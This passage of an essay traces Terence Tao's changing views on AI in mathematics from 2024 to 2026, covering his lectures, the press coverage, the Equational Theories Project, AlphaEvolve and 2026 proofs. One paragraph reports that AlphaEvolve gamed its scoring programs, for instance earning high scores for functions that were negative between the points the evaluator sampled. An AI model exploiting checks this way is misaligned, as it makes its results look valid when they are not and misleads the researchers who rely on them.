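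Tao later put more emphasis on this bottleneck. In March 2026, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless and that people now had to verify and evaluate thousands of theories for a single problem. Much of the interview was about the history of astronomy, which shows how badly such evaluation can work. According to the podcast's summary of the episode, verifying a correct idea can take decades or longer, and the better theory may at first make worse predictions. Copernicus was right to put the Sun at the centre, but he gave the planets circular orbits. His theory would have failed a test based only on accuracy because the circular orbits made his predictions worse.

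Mathematics is not entirely free of this problem either, because data can mislead people who look at the wrong examples. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *DANGER* (2024), an announcement for a workshop held three weeks after Tao's lecture, described mathematical data as immune from the false positives and negatives of physical measurement. Mathematical data is free of measurement errors, since the signature of a knot doesn't change from one day to the next, but the first conjecture in the knot study agreed with several large data sets and was still false. The mathematicians avoided being misled because they could look for counterexamples and then demand a proof, which a chemist can't do.

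A filter for correctness doesn't cover everything people want from research. In a later talk at Stanford, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao said that a checked proof doesn't capture goals such as connecting to the existing literature and training people. Training also matters for filtering, because mathematicians learn to judge arguments largely by producing their own. Sorting an AI's suggestions takes expertise too, as Tao had found with GPT-4. The London lecture's argument is therefore most convincing for experts in fields with good tests. It offers less to members of the public, who have no laboratory and often no expert to consult.

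Tao used the jet engine and fire hose comparisons again in December 2025, and the following March he was still saying that AI helps most where verification is strong, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Other mathematicians reached similar views. Ken Ono, who works for the AI company Axiom, compared language models to superb librarians in a 2026 interview with Physics Today and asked whether anyone would want their librarian to be their neurosurgeon. Ono also wanted Lean to do the checking, though he has a commercial interest in that view because Axiom works on this kind of verification.

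### The conversation with Loh and the response to the lecture

The recording lasts 53 minutes, according to Class Central's *The Potential for AI in Science and Mathematics*, so the conversation with Loh takes up about half of it. The conversation is much less well documented than the lecture. There seems to be no reliable transcript, and Oxford's notices don't list Loh's questions, so accounts of particular answers are hard to confirm without watching the video.

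Oxford published a short summary of the lecture on the day of the broadcast. Oxford Mathematics (2024) wrote that Tao "certainly sees a future where mathematics is embracing and benefiting from AI", and that AI might bring more people into the subject, including some non-professionals. Both points are fair, and the second matches his experience with the PFR volunteers. But the summary left out the medical and financial uses he thought unsafe, and his condition that someone must check the output. It also covered only mathematics, although the lecture's title put science first.

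No news outlet seems to have reported the lecture. DeepMind's silver medal result, which came out between the lecture and the broadcast, gave journalists a more dramatic story about AI and mathematics that summer. There is no reliable figure for how many people watched. Oxford Mathematics (2024) announced along with the recording that the department's YouTube channel had just passed half a million subscribers, but that figure measures the channel's reach rather than interest in Tao.

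The only other evidence is a few signs that the video circulated. On 16 August, Big Al (2024), a contributor to the blog Daily Speculations, shared it in *Smart guy talks about AI* with the official description and no comment on the argument. In November, the mathematician Yang-Hui He cited the lecture in his slides for *The AI Mathematician* (2024), a talk at the University of Hertfordshire. These mentions are too few to show what the public or mathematicians thought of the lecture.

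### The co-pilot and the graduate student

The press paid far more attention to Tao's interviews and posts than to the lecture, and mostly wanted to know whether AI would replace mathematicians. In the June interview, Christoph Drösser told him that Christian Szegedy and Tony Wu, two founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, expected mathematics to be "solved" in two or three years, meaning that machines would be better than any human at finding proofs. Tao called this timetable "maybe a little bit aggressive". He expected AI to become useful to mathematicians within three years, as a "great co-pilot" that could fill in a step they believed but couldn't prove.

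The headline reasonably focused on the co-pilot comparison but left out the date and Tao's doubts. Tao had said that another major breakthrough might make the xAI forecast come true. He said humans would still be driving "at least for now" and that things might be different in 50 years. He also saw no sign that AI was better than people at breaking a hard problem into easier ones, which is often the first step in proving a big conjecture. Asked separately why it was hard to train a mathematical AI, he said mathematicians publish their successes but not the failed attempts an AI could learn from.

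In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, and Tao posted the results of three experiments with a prototype. In the first, o1 correctly identified a theorem from a vague description, whereas an earlier GPT had invented the details. In the second, it solved a hard problem in complex analysis, but only with many hints. It made some serious mistakes and didn't find the key ideas itself. In the third, it broke a Lean project into sensible pieces, but its code contained errors because it lacked enough information about the current version of Lean.

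Tao wrote that the second experiment was like advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". In the next sentence, which Willison (2024) also quoted on his blog, Tao called this an improvement on earlier models, which had been closer to an actually incompetent student. Without that context, the phrase sounds like an insult. Tao thought one or two more rounds of improvement, together with tools such as proof assistants, might be enough to reach the level of a competent graduate student, at which point he could see the model being of significant use in research.

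Tao's experiments tested how well o1 could assist a mathematician, but NextShark's *‘World’s greatest living mathematician’ shares his thoughts on AI* presented them as evidence, correctly, that it fell short of replacing one. Tao later inserted the words "static simulation of a" before "graduate student" in his post, and he explained the difference in an October interview with The Atlantic, *We're Entering Uncharted Territory for Math* (Wong, 2024). UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024) reposted the interview as a contrast to the usual campus debate about students cheating with AI.

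Tao told Wong that people had misinterpreted the remark. He had meant that o1 was comparable to a graduate student as a research assistant for tedious steps, not in every respect. A student can learn from failure, whereas o1 would apologize, follow the correction for a while and sometimes return to the failed approach. A new session started from nothing. He thought AI should take on work that people don't already do well, such as studying thousands of equations at once, and that it could serve as "glue" between mathematicians and the strict language of proof assistants.

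TechCrunch's *The 'Mozart of Math' isn't worried about AI replacing math nerds* (2024) ended its headline with the word "ever" and opened its account of the interview by suggesting that AI might never beat its human teachers. As evidence, it quoted Tao's comparison with students, but it had inserted the word "today" into the quotation itself. Tao had told Wong that "at the frontier, we will always need humans and AI", which gives the headline some basis. But he was claiming that people will remain useful, not that AI will never surpass them at any part of the work, and in June he had left open what might happen in 50 years.

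*What Your Business Can Learn From the World's Greatest Mathematician's View* (2024) drew lessons for other workplaces from Tao's lack of worry about his own job. Tao had been talking about research mathematics, and even there he expected the work to change a great deal. He told Wong that mathematicians once compiled tables of sines and cosines for navigation, which computers now produce in seconds, and that 150 years ago they were valued mainly for solving partial differential equations, which software now does automatically. The profession survived because mathematicians moved on to other problems, and Tao expected them to do so again.

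## How the lectures changed from late 2024 to 2025, and what 2026 showed

In September 2024 Tao was still giving his standard lecture. The abstract for his Barcelona talk on 18 September matches the one for his PIMS talk eight days earlier. A week after the Barcelona talk, he announced a project to test the lecture's main proposal, that many strangers and machines work on a huge number of small problems while Lean checks everything. That project and a second one with Google DeepMind gave him new evidence for his later talks.

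### Twenty-two million small questions

The Equational Theories Project studied the laws an operation can obey. An operation combines two members of a set into a third, as addition does with numbers. The commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, uses the operation twice, and the associative law, x ∘ (y ∘ z) = (x ∘ y) ∘ z, uses it four times. There are 4,694 different laws that use it at most four times. The project aimed to determine, for each ordered pair of these laws, whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

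A mathematician can prove that one law implies another, usually by a chain of substitutions, or disprove it by finding an operation that obeys the first law but not the second. For example, averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 37% of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof. The others followed mainly from the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Nearly a third of the laws are so restrictive that only a set with a single member can obey them. To refute the false implications, volunteers ran programs that searched small multiplication tables and simple formulas such as x ∘ y = ax + by.

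These methods settled more than 99% of the questions within days. According to Hartnett, 238 remained after a month, about 30 at New Year and four at the end of March, by which time many volunteers had stopped participating. The group finished on 14 April 2025. The hardest case took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. In a variant restricted to finite sets, one question and its mirror image were still open when the paper appeared in December.

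The project showed that Lean could replace the human moderator of the Polymath projects at a scale no moderator could handle. Its mathematical value is less clear. Buzzard enjoyed the social experiment but found the mathematics boring, and the mathematician John Baez called it "a colossal waste of time". The volunteers did find a new construction, which they named magma cohomology. Baez, an expert on related ideas, said he had never seen it, which supports its novelty but doesn't show that it will be useful.

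### The forecasts of December 2024

Tao had expected AI to be ideal for this project. On 3 December 2024, he told OpenAI's forum that conventional computation had handled perhaps 99% of the questions. AI tools could redo much of that easy part but had not really contributed to the hard part. The 99% was a loose figure, since only 238 questions, about one in 93,000, were left after a month.

In the transcript of OpenAI's *The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning* (2025), Tao said progress had both exceeded and fallen short of his expectations. AI had done some tasks he had thought were several years away, but it was still not much use on questions that only about ten people in the world had considered seriously. He thought AI would need "quite a few more breakthroughs" to solve research-level problems autonomously. He expected mathematicians to go on writing papers, refereeing and teaching without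 major change for at least the next decade or two, whereas in Bath he had spoken only of the next few years.

His reason was the shortage of data. A researcher studying a new object may have only five or six facts about it, a few examples, and perhaps a vague analogy. Tao thought that AI, unlike people, doesn't reason well from so little, and that it might be a mistake to try to make it do so. Mark Chen of OpenAI hoped to prove him wrong, and Tao replied that he would love that.

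Tao also developed his case for dividing up mathematical work. He said that nobody expects one person to produce, edit, finance and act in a film, but a mathematician has to find the question, solve it, check the answer, write it up and give the talks. In his projects at the time, people were already specializing, some in formalization and others in managing the code or displaying the data.

James Donovan, the moderator, asked what would happen if AI produced mathematics that people could not verify or understand. Tao was not very worried then, though he was much more concerned by 2026. He said mathematicians already relied on enormous proofs that no one person understood, and coped by splitting them into pieces and trusting that a person or a computer understood each one. He said AI would speed up this trend, but he didn't see "a real phase change".

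In his New York lecture in early 2025, Tao returned to the gaps in AI's training data. According to a listener's blog post, Eternal Doorman's *Terence Tao and Daniel Tubbenhauer on Mathematics and AI*, he observed that AI has no access to the process by which mathematicians arrive at a difficult proof. He had told the OpenAI audience that students found his classes most valuable when his prepared proof failed and he had to repair it in front of them.

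His MathFest lecture in August 2025 still had the old abstract, and he still used the jet engine and fire hose comparisons in a conversation for the SAIR Foundation that December. By then, however, he had spent months testing a system that came much closer to the approach he had imagined in Bath, of trying one technique on a long list of problems.

### AlphaEvolve and the 2025 Olympiad

That system was Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for mathematical objects that score high on some measure, such as a dense packing of shapes. The user writes an evaluator, a program that scores any proposed solution. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best go into the next round. In most of the experiments, each program was itself a search method that had a fixed time, say 100 seconds,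 to improve on the best solution so far. One slow, compute-heavy call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two DeepMind mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems between January and late May 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two per problem, often working outside their own fields.

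Expert advice still made a large difference. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which AlphaEvolve had to build a small Nikodym set in a grid of q × q points. For every point of the grid, such a set must contain a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. When q is the square of a prime, the best known sets leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. After the team told it that q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how, it found several constructions that left out about that many.

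On a similar problem, the team combined tools in the way Tao had been recommending. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, a second AI system, Deep Think, proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes in the evaluators. For example, an evaluator that checks whether a function is positive only at sample points may give a high score to a function that is negative between them. This complicates Tao's argument in London that a good filter makes unreliable output useful. A filter that catches random errors may not be good enough when a system searches for outputs that pass it. Lean is much harder to exploit than a hastily written scoring program, but few sciences have anything like it.

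Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new insight.

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the IMO. Quanta Magazine calls this the tipping point, because mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to try them on research and found them useful. In a post that month, Tao warned against treating AI's ability as a single quantity. He wrote that what a system can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets and with how people report the results. IMO contestants work alone, with only pen and paper. The gold medal threshold was 35 points out of 42, the score for five complete solutions, so even a small advantage could decide whether a system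 reached it.

His warning applies to much of the evidence about AI in mathematics. He later told Quanta Magazine that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The AlphaEvolve paper is more informative than most because it also reports the failures.

### Michael Harris's criticism

The mathematician Michael Harris objected mainly that Tao left out the role of companies and investors. In *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, he accepts that Tao's *Machine assisted proof* makes "a pretty good case" for the mathematical value of AI, and thinks the London lecture made a better one. But Tao had written that he saw no reason why a certain kind of automation would not be achievable "as technology advances". To Harris, this makes technology sound like a self-driving bulldozer, when companies and investors decide what to build. He argues that their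 main goals are an enormous return on investment and a good position in a future automated arms race.

Harris also disliked Tao's term "project manager" for the person who coordinates a large collaboration. He suggested alternatives such as orchestra conductor or team leader, and feared that mathematicians would import corporate values along with the vocabulary. He doubted that big projects would enrich the work of people without advanced training. As a warning, he cited Gaspard de Prony, who organized the calculation of logarithms on an industrial scale and found that the workers with "the most limited intelligence" made the fewest errors. He also complained that Tao ignored the environmental impact of AI in his article and mentioned it only once in the lecture, when he called current models energy-intensive. Harris would require proposals to mechanize mathematics to include energy, carbon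 and water ratings.

Tao has addressed some of this himself, and he later accepted much of Harris's first point. In London he acknowledged that private industry had "orders of magnitude more resources" and that academics could not compete in building the biggest models. He wanted research into lighter models that could run on a computer in a lab, and thought public funding could help. By August 2026, he was writing that the AI industry's financial incentives rewarded achievements that were easy to quote and benchmark, and that mathematicians should adopt the tools on their own terms rather than the vendors'.

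Unlike de Prony's workers, Tao's volunteers chose their tasks and could leave, but this doesn't help mathematicians whose employers might divide up their work in the same way. Tao has no comparable answer on energy. In his 2026 essay, he sets aside AI's effects outside mathematics as too vast a topic.

Harris also collected complaints that Tao was too cautious. One commenter called the article out of date before its January 2025 publication. Szegedy, who expected a superhuman AI mathematician by 2026, wrote after a long conversation with Tao that Tao seemed out of touch with what was coming.

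### From capability to values

Tao changed his abstract for a lecture at IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA, on 10 February 2026. The old abstract opened with the centuries-long history of mechanical calculation. The new one, for *Machine assistance and the future of research mathematics* (2026), opens with tools that have "matured rapidly in the last few years" and includes online collaboration alongside proof assistants and language models.

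According to OpenAI, he said at IPAM in March that AI was "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because it "saves more time than it wastes". Eighteen months earlier, he had compared o1 to a mediocre graduate student. By March he was giving AI lemmas that he thought he could prove but didn't want to work out himself, but he still did not find it useful at the deepest level of solving a problem.

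His main evidence came from about 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős. In the conversation published by OpenAI, Tao said that AI had solved perhaps 20 or 30 of them with little supervision, but that these were mostly neglected ones. It had not really helped with problems that mathematicians had already spent a lot of effort on. That changed in May, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in geometry (Fortune, 2026).

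In his July 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, Tao turned from what AI could do to what mathematicians should value, asking the audience to assume that AI would soon handle a reasonable share of research-level work. The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), gives only one recent result about capability. It comes from the First Proof project, which tested four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten. The cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

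Tao argues that the goals of mathematics used to advance together. Solving a hard problem usually produced new techniques, trained students and led to better textbooks, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress. AI could now raise that number without producing the other benefits. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

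Tao divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and incorporating it into the standard theory of the field. AI has sped up the first two stages most, so he expects a backlog of proofs at the later stages as mathematics moves from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance".

Better AI writing would solve only part of this problem. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or a lemma written with unusual care, and readers can use them to decide where to slow down. A very polished AI proof can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

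Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for explaining and refereeing. He thinks authors should not publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if it had been formally verified. This is a marked change from December 2024, when he was willing to trust a computer for the parts nobody understood. He had also left open whether an AI might become a co-author, but he has since quoted with approval the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics that reserves credit and responsibility for humans.

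His rule has a drawback, because other mathematicians can use a verified theorem even if nobody understands its proof. Tao's best argument for the rule is that most practical applications come later. The Simons Foundation quotes him saying that engineers and physicists "want the textbooks" and won't dig through the latest papers.

### The forecasts and the proofs of 2026

Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. According to Quanta Magazine, the prize question is how a fluid can behave when the forces acting on it are smooth. In March, Tao had still found AI more useful for scanning known methods than for deep original ideas.

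A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. As late as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had brought a proof any closer. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had produced with the company's model Claude. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof covers a more general form of the hypothesis and runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. The next day, according to Williams, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step.

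| Date | Tao's forecast | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | With the right tools, 2026-level AI will be a trustworthy co-author | Correct, though it understated AI's share of the work |
| January 2024 | Superintelligent AI solving complex problems autonomously is science fiction | Too cautious about solving problems, though people still direct the work |
| January 2024 | Formal proofs could come to take less work than informal ones | True of the Riemann hypothesis |
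| July 2024 | AI will basically be a useful assistant for the next few years at least | Out of date in about two years |
| December 2024 | AI needs quite a few more breakthroughs to solve research problems autonomously | AI solved major open problems within two years |
| December 2024 | Papers, refereeing and teaching will not change much for a decade or two | In doubt, since Tao himself now expects turbulence |

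The Decoder had already judged in August that Tao's co-author forecast was accurate. Its most perceptive part was his condition about tools. Mathematicians can trust 17.4 million lines of Lean because proof checkers have verified them, however often Claude makes mistakes elsewhere. But Tao expected AI to be a colleague, and by November it was producing proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations. Szegedy's forecast for 2026 was closer than Tao's on solving problems.

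Tao more accurately predicted the difficulties that success would bring. In August, he warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Three months later, they had such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge tried to write a readable version of his proof, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Mathematicians can now rely on the result, but by Tao's rule the proof is still incomplete.
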